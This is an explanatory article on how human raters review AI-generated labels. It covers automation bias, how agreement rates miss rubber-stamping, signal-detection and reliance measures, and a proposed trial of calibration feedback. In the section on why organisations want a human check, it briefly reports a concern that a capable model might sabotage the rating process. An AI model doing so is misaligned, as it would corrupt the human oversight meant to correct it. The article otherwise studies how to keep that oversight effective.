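# Feedback on Agreement with Experts for People Who Review AI-Generated Labels

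## How people review AI-generated labels and why they may stop judging for themselves

Data labelling, or annotation, means sorting items into categories, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, whether a sentence is true, or which year an emission figure in a table belongs to. Organisations use the labels to train and test AI models and to decide what happens to the items themselves. People used to assign these labels from scratch. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now produce them in bulk, and people increasingly check and correct the models' output instead. *DALL* (2026), a paper on semi-automated labelling, describes this shift.

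Reviewers who agree with a model's label may or may not have looked at the item. One remedy for agreeing without looking is to mix in items that experts have already labelled and show reviewers afterwards how their decisions compare with the experts'. Whether this feedback keeps reviewers judging for themselves depends largely on why they stop.

### The review task

A rater (a person who assigns or checks labels) at a social media platform might see a post in which a football fan swears at a rival club's supporters. The screen also shows the AI suggestion, which is the label a model proposes before the rater decides. Here it is "hate speech". The suggestion is wrong because the platform's rules reserve that label for attacks on protected groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, and football supporters are not a protected group. The rater enters a final decision, with or without reading the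 post.

Models sometimes mistake offensive posts for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest machine-assigned hate scores and found that, on average, 38% of them were offensive but attacked no protected group.

For most posts, nobody ever finds out whether the rater was right. But some are known items, posts that experts have already labelled and the platform has added to the queue to test or teach raters. The experts' answer is the reference decision. Suppose the football post is a known item and the rater accepted "hate speech". The rater later gets a message saying that the experts chose "not hate speech" and the rater chose "hate speech". Calibration feedback means messages like this and summaries of them, such as a weekly agreement rate, the share of known items on which the rater's final decision matches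 the reference decision.

The message shows whether the rater was right and, since the rater also saw the AI suggestion, whether the model was right.

| | AI suggestion is right | AI suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts it | Both right | Both wrong (over-reliance) |
| Rater rejects it | Model right, rater wrong (under-reliance) | Model wrong; rater right if the replacement label is right |

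The table makes the lesson of the football post look clearer than it is. A rater could learn that applying the rules means checking who the target is, or that the model mistakes swearing for hate. Or the rater may just trust the model less overall and reject more suggestions, including right ones. That would not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. All of this also assumes that the experts are right, but experts make mistakes and disagree, including about hate speech.

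The platform needs independent judgement, meaning that raters base each decision on their own assessment of the item and so can depart from the AI suggestion when it is wrong. Rubber-stamping means accepting suggestions without assessing the item. A single accepted suggestion doesn't show which of these the rater did. A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't show it either, because a rater who accepts every suggestion scores exactly as well as the model. Items on which the AI suggestion is known to be wrong, called model-error items, are more informative, and measuring reliance on the AI requires separate formulas.

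Calibration feedback compares a rater's decisions with an outside standard. It is easy to confuse with confidence calibration, which is the match between how sure raters say they are and how often they are right. Feedback could improve a rater's agreement with experts without changing their confidence calibration, or the reverse. A rater who claims to be 70% sure about each of 100 posts and gets 70 right has perfect confidence calibration but disagrees with the experts on 30 posts. Another rater may match the experts on 95 of the posts but have poor confidence calibration because they claim to be only 60% sure about each one.

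### Why organisations want the human check

The simplest reason people review AI-generated labels is that the models are not good enough alone. Evidence in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* suggests that fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Platforms seem to act on a similar view. X automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech, according to its 2024 transparency report, as cited in *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of moderators' well-being.

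Another reason for human oversight is that the law sometimes requires it, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, also give practical and ethical reasons: a person can step in when a system fails or discriminates, and someone remains accountable for decisions that affect people's lives.

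Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that much of this will hold even once models label better than people do. People and models make partly different errors, so each can catch some of the other's. Human values also change, and a model may not correctly predict what people will want in a new situation. Jain and colleagues are also concerned that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the rating process, which is a reason not to leave rating entirely to models.

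These reasons all depend on the rater actually judging the label. If the rater copies the model's suggestion, the organisation pays for a human check but receives the model's own label, recorded as a human judgement.

### Why a rater might stop judging

This problem is usually called automation bias. The AI Act describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an AI system's output, and Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable human overseers to stay aware of that tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes clear that the requirement concerns awareness. Whether awareness changes people's decisions is an empirical question.

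In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) explain why reviewers may stop judging for themselves by drawing on survey research, where one coder often checks another's codes. Reviewers save mental effort by accepting an answer that is already there. They use shortcuts instead of assessing each case. They are less critical of a source they like or think competent. They also expect the suggestions to follow some logic, so they assume an odd one has a reason behind it.

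A related problem is anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. An anchored rater examines the item but starts from the suggested label, and may settle for any plausible label. Telling raters to look at the item might therefore help those who rubber-stamp suggestions, but probably not those who are anchored, since they have already looked.

Reviewing can also wear people down. Faas and colleagues asked four small groups of domain experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so any measure that makes them redo the work undermines their reason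 for using it. One proposed countermeasure it lists is "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its staff for over-reliance. Putting model-error items in a labelling queue applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

Three experiments from 2025 indicate roughly how large the problem is. None of them compared raters who received calibration feedback with raters who did not, so they don't show whether this remedy works.

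### How far suggestions move the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators (410 according to their preprint) and 7,000 annotations. The annotators were crowdworkers who read excerpts from recorded community conversations, most of them about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes applied (for example, "Getting back to normal"). Five annotators worked on each of 200 excerpts. One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text below the excerpt, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights already placed on the answer options. Schroeder and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

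The suggestions saved no time. Raters without them spent 54 seconds on a New York excerpt on average, and raters with them spent between 66 and 91 seconds. Raters with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the longer times may not mean that the suggestions themselves slowed them down.

Other teams have saved time by showing annotators the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time to judge the emotions in short texts when the researchers hid these labels. Agreement fell only slightly, and the team went back to having them verify the model's output. Two annotators provide little basis for any conclusion, but the decision is understandable. The team could see the time saved immediately, but not any loss of independent judgment, and deferring to the model would raise agreement with it.

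In the New York experiments, raters also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task when they saw suggestions of any form. They did not do significantly better or worse on comprehension questions, which 11.6% of raters failed across all conditions. Those questions were easy by design, so they might not have detected a subtler gain or loss. Still, a rater's growing confidence is poor evidence of careful review if suggestions alone can increase it.

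Schroeder and colleagues' main result is that raters chose GPT-4's labels more often when they saw them as suggestions. For each excerpt, the researchers measured the share of GPT-4's proposed labels that at least three of the five raters also chose. This share was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how they appeared. It stayed in that range when raters knew that the labels came from AI. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

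Such a shift can change a study's conclusions. Unassisted raters applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while raters who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. An analyst with only the assisted labels would think that evidence mattered far more in these people's vaccine decisions than the unassisted labels suggest.

Showing raters a model's suggestions can also make the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 output averaged 0.47 against labels from the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against labels from raters who had reviewed its suggestions. Building known items from reviewed suggestions risks the same circularity, because the reference decisions can be biased towards the model's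 labels, and a rater who defers to the model then appears to agree with the experts.

This doesn't prove that the raters accepted errors, because the task has no single right answer. Unassisted raters had 20 labels to remember and may well have overlooked themes they would have noticed with a suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, the model found several examples that human annotators had missed. The team still showed annotators its output only after they had entered a first judgement, to keep that judgement independent. Schroeder's raters saw the suggestion first, and their data can't show whether the suggestion was a useful reminder or the raters deferred to it, because telling the two apart requires a task with right answers.

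### What raters do with wrong suggestions

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, "according to the AI", and the crowdworkers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures by hand rather than using an AI, so they knew which were wrong and in what way. Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had a wrong figure and three had a right one.

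Some participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Participants who had to supply a value rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that took account of participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but those who had to supply a value still made fewer corrections.

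Participants became more reluctant to reject anything, which is different from becoming better at spotting errors, so the 68% is only partly good news. The effect on overall accuracy depends on the mix of items. Where nearly all suggestions are right, this reluctance lowers accuracy very little and may even raise it, so a platform that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that reviewers were missing more of the few errors they are there to catch.

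Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong emission category, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule in the instructions. Many of those who missed the broken rules probably checked the figure but did not understand the rule. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and mindless clicking would be quicker. In the football example, a rater who thinks that any vicious insult counts as hate speech would accept the model's label even after reading the whole post.

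Every participant in this experiment saw suggestions, so Beck and colleagues could not measure how many of the errors people would have made without them. Jain and colleagues could measure this in their study, where raters judged whether single sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The researchers compared these judgements with labels from people trained in fact-checking. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. The researchers calculated this figure by running the assistant 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

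Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. These are the sentences where a human check is worth having, so the study tested how the assistant's help affected raters on them. Ten separate groups took part, with an average of 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different portions of the assistant's output. The table gives the results of Jain and colleagues for the unaided group and seven of the others.

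| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Rater accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Significantly lower |
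| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Debate: two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest forms of help raised raters' accuracy most when the assistant was right and lowered it most when the assistant was wrong. When raters saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their odds of answering correctly on sentences the assistant got wrong were less than half those of unaided raters (an odds ratio of about 0.46, from a regression coefficient of −0.768). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy on the 280 sentences did not improve significantly.

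Debate and search results alone caused no over-reliance, but they did not help raters either. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored them. The debate screens held twice as much text as the next longest form of help, which would discourage many people from reading them. A low rate of over-reliance therefore does not always show that raters judged independently, since they may have got nothing from the assistant.

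Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, was the only approach that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw this material were 73.3% accurate overall, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. This is likely because the quotations were often sound even when the verdict was not, and raters had to draw their own conclusions.

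These sentences were unusually hard, and the assistant got about four in ten of them wrong, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a routine queue. Raters who worked without the AI also got more than a third of the sentences the assistant got wrong incorrect, so accepting a wrong suggestion is not always a sign of over-reliance.

### Warnings, pay and experience

The raters in Jain's experiments knew that the assistant could be wrong, because they had read in the tutorial that it was still learning and made mistakes. They also saw a warning beside its output, but they still relied on it too much. The experiments had no group without warnings, so the warnings may have reduced over-reliance, but they were not enough to prevent it. This is relevant to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness.

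Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In an additional experiment, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to a rater's hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the assistant had got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Beck and colleagues promised £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants and found no meaningful change in any of their measures. The sum was small, and most participants could expect not to get it. But if many errors come from not understanding the rules, a larger sum might not have helped much more.

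Attitudes to AI mattered more than pay. Beck and colleagues surveyed people's views on AI and automation a week before the labelling task, and 1,230 of the eventual participants answered. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right ones. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It is still a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in ways that nobody measured. General distrust of AI is also of limited use to an organisation, because it does not help a rater identify which suggestions to distrust.

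The effects of AI assistance also changed with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy over the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that gain may reflect who chose to return. On the low-confidence sentences, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered overall accuracy. People who are better at a task lose more accuracy when they defer to a model that is worse at it than they are.

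In Beck's experiment, early errors by the AI had no measurable effect on how participants reviewed later tables. Some participants started with three wrong figures in a row and others with three right ones, but both groups treated the remaining seven tables much alike. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table afresh. Another possibility is that many never noticed the errors. As described, the experiment gave no feedback on whether the early figures were right, so only participants who caught the mistakes themselves could learn from them.

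## Measuring independent judgement apart from agreement

Agreement rates can rank a rater who approves the AI's labels without checking them above one who reviews them carefully, so they are not a reliable measure of whether raters still judge for themselves. An organisation that wants to measure this will probably still look at agreement rates first, because they are easy to calculate from any set of items with known answers.

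### Why the agreement rate misses rubber-stamping

Suppose a model labels a share q of the items correctly. Where the AI suggestion is right, the rater's final decision matches the reference decision a share c of the time. Where the suggestion is wrong, it matches a share w of the time. The rater's agreement rate A is then

A = qc + (1 − q)w

A rubber-stamper accepts everything, so c is 1, w is 0, and A equals q. If the model is right on 90% of posts, the rubber-stamper scores 90%. A second rater reads every post and matches the experts on 88% of the posts the model got right and 70% of the posts it got wrong. This rater's agreement rate is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 86.2%. A manager who ranked staff by agreement would therefore place this rater below the rubber-stamper, even though the platform pays people to catch the model's errors and this rater catches 70% of them.

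Correct suggestions are nine times as common as wrong ones here, so c counts nine times as much as w. The careful rater gains only 7 points by catching 70% of the model's errors, but loses 10.8 points through mistakes on correct suggestions.

Showing raters how often they agree with the experts could make matters worse. In a task with two labels, if the AI's suggestions match the experts' labels 90% of the time, a rater who accepts 80% of suggestions at random would agree with the experts 74% of the time, and one who accepts 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues explain in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that when the model is right more often than not, accepting more recommendations "blindly" raises expected accuracy without any better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. So a rater who wants a higher weekly agreement rate can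 simply accept more suggestions, which is the habit that the feedback should discourage.

### When review improves the labels

Review improves the labels if A is greater than q, the accuracy of the model alone. Substituting the formula for A and rearranging gives

(1 − q)w > q(1 − c)

The left side is the share of all items on which the rater corrects the model. The right side is the share on which the rater replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The careful rater above corrects the model on 7% of items but introduces errors on 10.8%, so the labels would have been more accurate without the review.

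A rater with c = 0.97 and w = 0.60 passes the test. Out of 1,000 posts, this rater corrects 60 wrong labels and makes 27 correct labels wrong, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93.3%. The rater catches fewer of the model's errors than the careful rater, but still improves accuracy because they change few correct labels.

Whether a rater passes also depends on the model's accuracy. The condition is equivalent to w/(1 − c) > q/(1 − q), and for this rater the left side is 20, so review helps as long as the model is right less than about 95% of the time. If the organisation switches to a model that is right 99% of the time and the rater works exactly as before, reviewing 1,000 posts produces 6 corrections and about 30 spoiled labels. In practice c and w would probably change too, since a better model makes different errors, but the organisation still can't assume that a review process that helped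 with the old model will help with the new one.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If letting a model error through is v times as bad as changing a correct label to a wrong one, the left side becomes v(1 − q)w. A platform that is much more concerned about missed hate speech than about wrongly removed posts, or the reverse, would need a separate calculation for each kind of error. All these formulas also assume that the reference decisions are correct.

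People do fail this test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars to decide whether the asking price in an online listing was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had set the reference decisions. Participants saw advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all decisions (wrong advice in 9.7% and right advice in 20.8%). They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

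This was a pricing task with lay participants and no feedback, so the figures have little relevance to trained raters. They do show that frequent disagreement with a model is not evidence of useful review.

### Telling discrimination from general scepticism

An increase in w does not prove better judgement either, because a rater can catch more errors just by rejecting more labels, including correct ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes better judgement from a greater tendency to reject.

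When the rater sees the football post with the suggestion "hate speech", they get some sense of how well the label fits. Right suggestions usually seem to fit better than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong labels look plausible and some right ones look odd. The rater accepts a suggestion when its apparent fit passes a threshold.

A rater's decisions can change because the rater gets better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones (discrimination) or because the threshold for accepting a label moves. Discrimination improves when a rater starts checking who the target is and sees that "hate speech" fits the football post badly but still fits a racist post well. If the rater trusts the model less overall, only the threshold rises.

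Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of right suggestions that the rater accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong suggestions that the rater accepts, which is the rate of over-reliance. The rate of under-reliance is 1 − H. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

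d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is 0 for a rater who accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The threshold is negative for a rater who tends to accept suggestions and positive for one who tends to reject them. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that the sense of fit follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong suggestions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas to study how people take advice from AI.

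In a task with two labels, H equals c and F equals 1 − w, because rejecting a wrong suggestion leaves only the right label. With more labels, a rater can reject a wrong suggestion and pick another wrong label, so w may be lower than 1 − F.

Suppose an organisation has a two-label task and a model that is right 90% of the time. After it introduces feedback, its raters change as follows.

| | Before | After |
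|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (H) | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (F) | 80% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Threshold | −1.24 | −0.64 |
| Agreement rate | 87.5% | 80.5% |

Discrimination has hardly changed, although the organisation could truthfully announce that over-reliance has fallen by 20 points. The raters have become more sceptical of all suggestions, and because most suggestions are right, the labels are now worse. Out of 1,000 items, the raters catch 20 more errors but wrongly change 90 more correct labels. This would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than four and a half times as much harm as a wrongly changed label.

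If the raters had instead kept accepting 95% of right suggestions while accepting only 60% of wrong ones, d′ would have risen to 1.39 and the agreement rate to 89.5%. Their judgement would have improved, although they would still have scored slightly below the model alone.

The threshold can also move the other way and make an intervention look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues compared four versions of their car-pricing tool. The simplest showed only the model's overall verdict. The others added an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, or both additions. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest version to 66.9% with the fullest, which looks like a success for the richer display.

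With the fullest version, participants accepted right advice more often than with the simplest (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). From these rates, the formulas above give a d′ of about 0.31 for the simplest version and 0.38 for the fullest, while the threshold falls from −0.31 to −0.56. Participants had mostly become more willing to accept the advice, which raised their scores because the advice was right more often than they were.

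Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only on listings where the photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. There, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Explanations were less clearly harmful. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the drop in overrides of wrong advice, from 40.0% to 37.7%, was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that either addition improved discrimination, though their experiment could have missed a small gain.

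### Recording an answer before the suggestion appears

Even d′ doesn't show what the rater would have decided alone. Jain's unaided raters also misjudged many of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so a rater with a low w might be working independently but find those items hard.

One way to measure reviewers' independent judgement is to ask for an answer before the AI's suggestion appears and a final answer afterwards. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found that 20 collected an initial decision, but nearly all the participants in these experiments were novices.

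The initial answer makes it possible to classify decisions like this:

| First answer and AI suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, suggestion wrong | Rater rightly kept their own answer | Suggestion led the rater into an error |
| First answer wrong, suggestion right | Suggestion helped the rater | Rater wrongly kept their own answer |
| First answer and suggestion match | Reliance unclear | Reliance unclear |

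Two common measures come from the first two rows. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the rater keeps when the suggestion is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the rater changes to the suggestion when the suggestion is right. The ideal rater scores 1 on both. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a rater who always adopts the suggestion has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a rater who never changes an answer has the reverse.

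Berger and colleagues applied this approach to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake hotel reviews and judging news headlines. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were mostly too reluctant to take advice, whereas the raters in the labelling experiments were strongly influenced by the model's suggestions. The procedure may explain part of the difference, because people who have already committed to an answer may not want to abandon it.

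The 80% also doesn't mean that people were good at spotting the AI's errors, because a high RSR can reflect stubbornness as well as judgement. Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. These tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time but sided with its right answers 71% of the time. With them, overall accuracy was about 4.5 points higher than when people received the AI's advice directly. The people who had seen the AI's advice rejected more of its errors than the tiebreakers did, largely because they stuck to their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

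The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for label review. If a rater's first answer to the football post is "hate speech" and the model then suggests "hate speech", nobody can tell whether the suggestion mattered. The rater might have kept the answer anyway, or they might have been about to reread the rules when the suggestion reassured them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases because reliance cannot be inferred from them. This is reasonable, but it leaves out every error that the rater and the model share, and an organisation would want its reviewers to stop making those errors.

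Raters' first answers, given before they see the AI's suggestion, may not stay independent for long either. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence people's first answers, and they adjusted their analysis to account for this. In the same way, a rater who has seen thousands of a model's suggestions may have started to label as the model does.

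Asking for a first answer also changes the work. A rater who must enter a label before seeing the suggestion can't rubber-stamp it at that point, and the organisation loses much of the time it hoped to save. Someone who judges carefully under these conditions might still accept every suggestion in the ordinary queue.

A comparison group avoids this difficulty. For datasets without recorded first answers, Berger and colleagues used people who had worked without AI to estimate how many would have disagreed with it. Suppose that 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on an item, but only 10% of people who see its answer do. Disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. The method works for groups but not for individual raters. When everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI, the acceptance rate is undefined, but Berger and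 colleagues recorded it as zero, which probably makes people look more resistant to advice than they were.

### How much each kind of mistake costs

Once first answers are available, researchers can calculate how much accuracy a rater loses by relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much by relying on it for the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers as well as the available information allows.

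Suppose a rater and the model disagree on 100 items, and the model is right on 60 and the rater on 40. The rater follows the model on 70 items, 45 where it is right and 25 where it is wrong, and so gets 60 right answers. If the available information allowed perfect choices, an ideal decision-maker would get all 100. One who had to follow the model exactly 70 times would follow it on the 60 items where it is right and on 10 others, and get 90. So the rater loses 10 right answers by following the model too often and another 30 by following it on the wrong items, and telling the rater to trust the model less would address the smaller of these losses.

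Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. Such a task is a poor test of whether feedback improves review, because the reviewers have hardly anything to contribute.

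The results depend on how good the ideal decision-maker is assumed to be. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues gave this imaginary person the benefit of hindsight, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious version.

An ideal rater weighs the model's suggestion against their own reading of the post. Suppose that both labels are equally common, the model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's. If the rater's own reading makes "not hate speech" four times as likely as "hate speech" and the model suggests "hate speech", the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the model's label, and the rater should accept it. If the rater's reading makes "not hate speech" twenty times as likely, the rater should reject the suggestion. With a much better model, an ideal rater would accept almost every suggestion and look much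 like a rubber-stamper, apart from a few confident rejections.

Real users seem to give good aids too little weight. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, had 127 people do a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their performance with that of an optimal strategy. Task difficulty and aid reliability varied between participants. People always fell short of the optimum, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not rely on the aid more when they had better reason to. Earlier research, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises, suggested that this happens because users move their threshold in the direction of the aid's advice, but not far enough.

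This is compatible with the evidence of over-reliance, because people can accept too many wrong suggestions and still use a model less than they should. Mishra's participants accepted wrong advice about 61% of the time, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice. Someone who measured only over-reliance would have reason to make them more sceptical, which would probably have lowered their accuracy further. None of these experiments tested whether feedback changes how people weigh advice, and the aid in *Leaving money on the table* was not a label review system.

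### Too few errors to measure

The items most useful for measuring independent judgement, those the model labelled wrongly, are also the rarest. If a rater completes 200 known items and the model has a 10% error rate, the rater's w is estimated from only about 20 items. If the rater gets 12 of them right, the estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20), or about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.81, so the organisation cannot tell whether this rater misses most of the model's errors or catches four in five.

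The estimate of c will look precise because it is based on 180 items. At c = 0.97, the interval is only about ±2.5 points.

Narrowing the interval for w to ±10 points would take about 92 model-error items, or 920 known items at the same error rate. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take nearly 3,700 known items. Measuring change is harder. If the rater gets 20 new model-error items after a month of feedback, the interval around the difference between the two estimates is about ±30 points, so even a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 could be luck. Measures based on first answers use even fewer items. If the rater's first answer was right on 12 of the 20 model-error items, RSR is calculated from only those 12.

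An organisation can get better estimates by adding items the model labelled wrongly to the queue. It should then estimate c and w separately and combine them using the model's error rate in the ordinary queue, because the raw agreement rate on the known items would reflect an unusually difficult mix.

Small numbers can also produce a misleading d′. A rater who accepts every suggestion has hit and false-alarm rates of 100%, for which z is infinite. One common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses when measuring how well people recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. For a rater who accepts all of 180 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones, this gives rates of 99.7% and 97.6% and a d′ of about 0.79. The raters in the earlier example have nearly the same d′,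 but this rater does not discriminate at all. The difference between the two rates arises because the correction affects the smaller group of items more. Reports of d′ for individual raters should therefore include the acceptance counts.

Pooling raters helps answer questions about the whole workforce, but the benefit is limited if they all judge the same few items. Mishra and colleagues had 3,840 decisions, but their pool contained only 16 listings with wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the photo-based and specification-based verdicts disagreed and 31.2% when the two verdicts agreed. But this comparison had only eight listings on each side, and the difference was not statistically significant across listings. In their data, listings differed far more from one another than participants did. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this, because they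 would have judged the same 16 listings.

### A trial that would isolate the effect of feedback

If raters catch more model errors after an organisation introduces feedback, they might have learned the labelling rules better, become more careful with AI suggestions, grown suspicious of the model, or just gained practice. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, but a randomised trial with four groups could separate most of them. Half the raters would see AI suggestions and half would not. Within each half, some would receive calibration feedback on items with known answers, and the others would complete the same items without learning the answers.

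After this training period, all four groups would label a test block of new items without feedback, and the groups that had suggestions before would keep them. New items prevent raters from scoring well just by remembering the experts' answers, and withholding feedback shows whether its effects last. Because everyone labels the same items, the researchers can also examine how raters who never saw a suggestion did on the items where the model was wrong.

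Suppose that the raters matched the reference decision on these shares of the model-error items in the test block. The figures are invented.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI suggestions | 70% | 78% |
| AI suggestions | 45% | 65% |

Feedback added 8 points among raters who had no suggestions and 20 among raters who did. The 8 points must come from better labelling, since those raters had no suggestions to rely on. The extra 12 points, called the interaction, are the best estimate of how much feedback changed the way raters handled suggestions.

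The researchers would still need the results for items where the model was right. In a two-label task, suppose the feedback also lowered acceptance of right suggestions from 96% to 86%. Reviewers would then have become slightly worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, with d′ falling from 1.63 to 1.47, and the 20-point gain on model errors would reflect general scepticism.

Raters also learn slightly different things from feedback in the two halves of the trial, because only those who see suggestions can learn whether the model was right. To find out which information matters, the researchers would need more groups that each receive only one kind of information.

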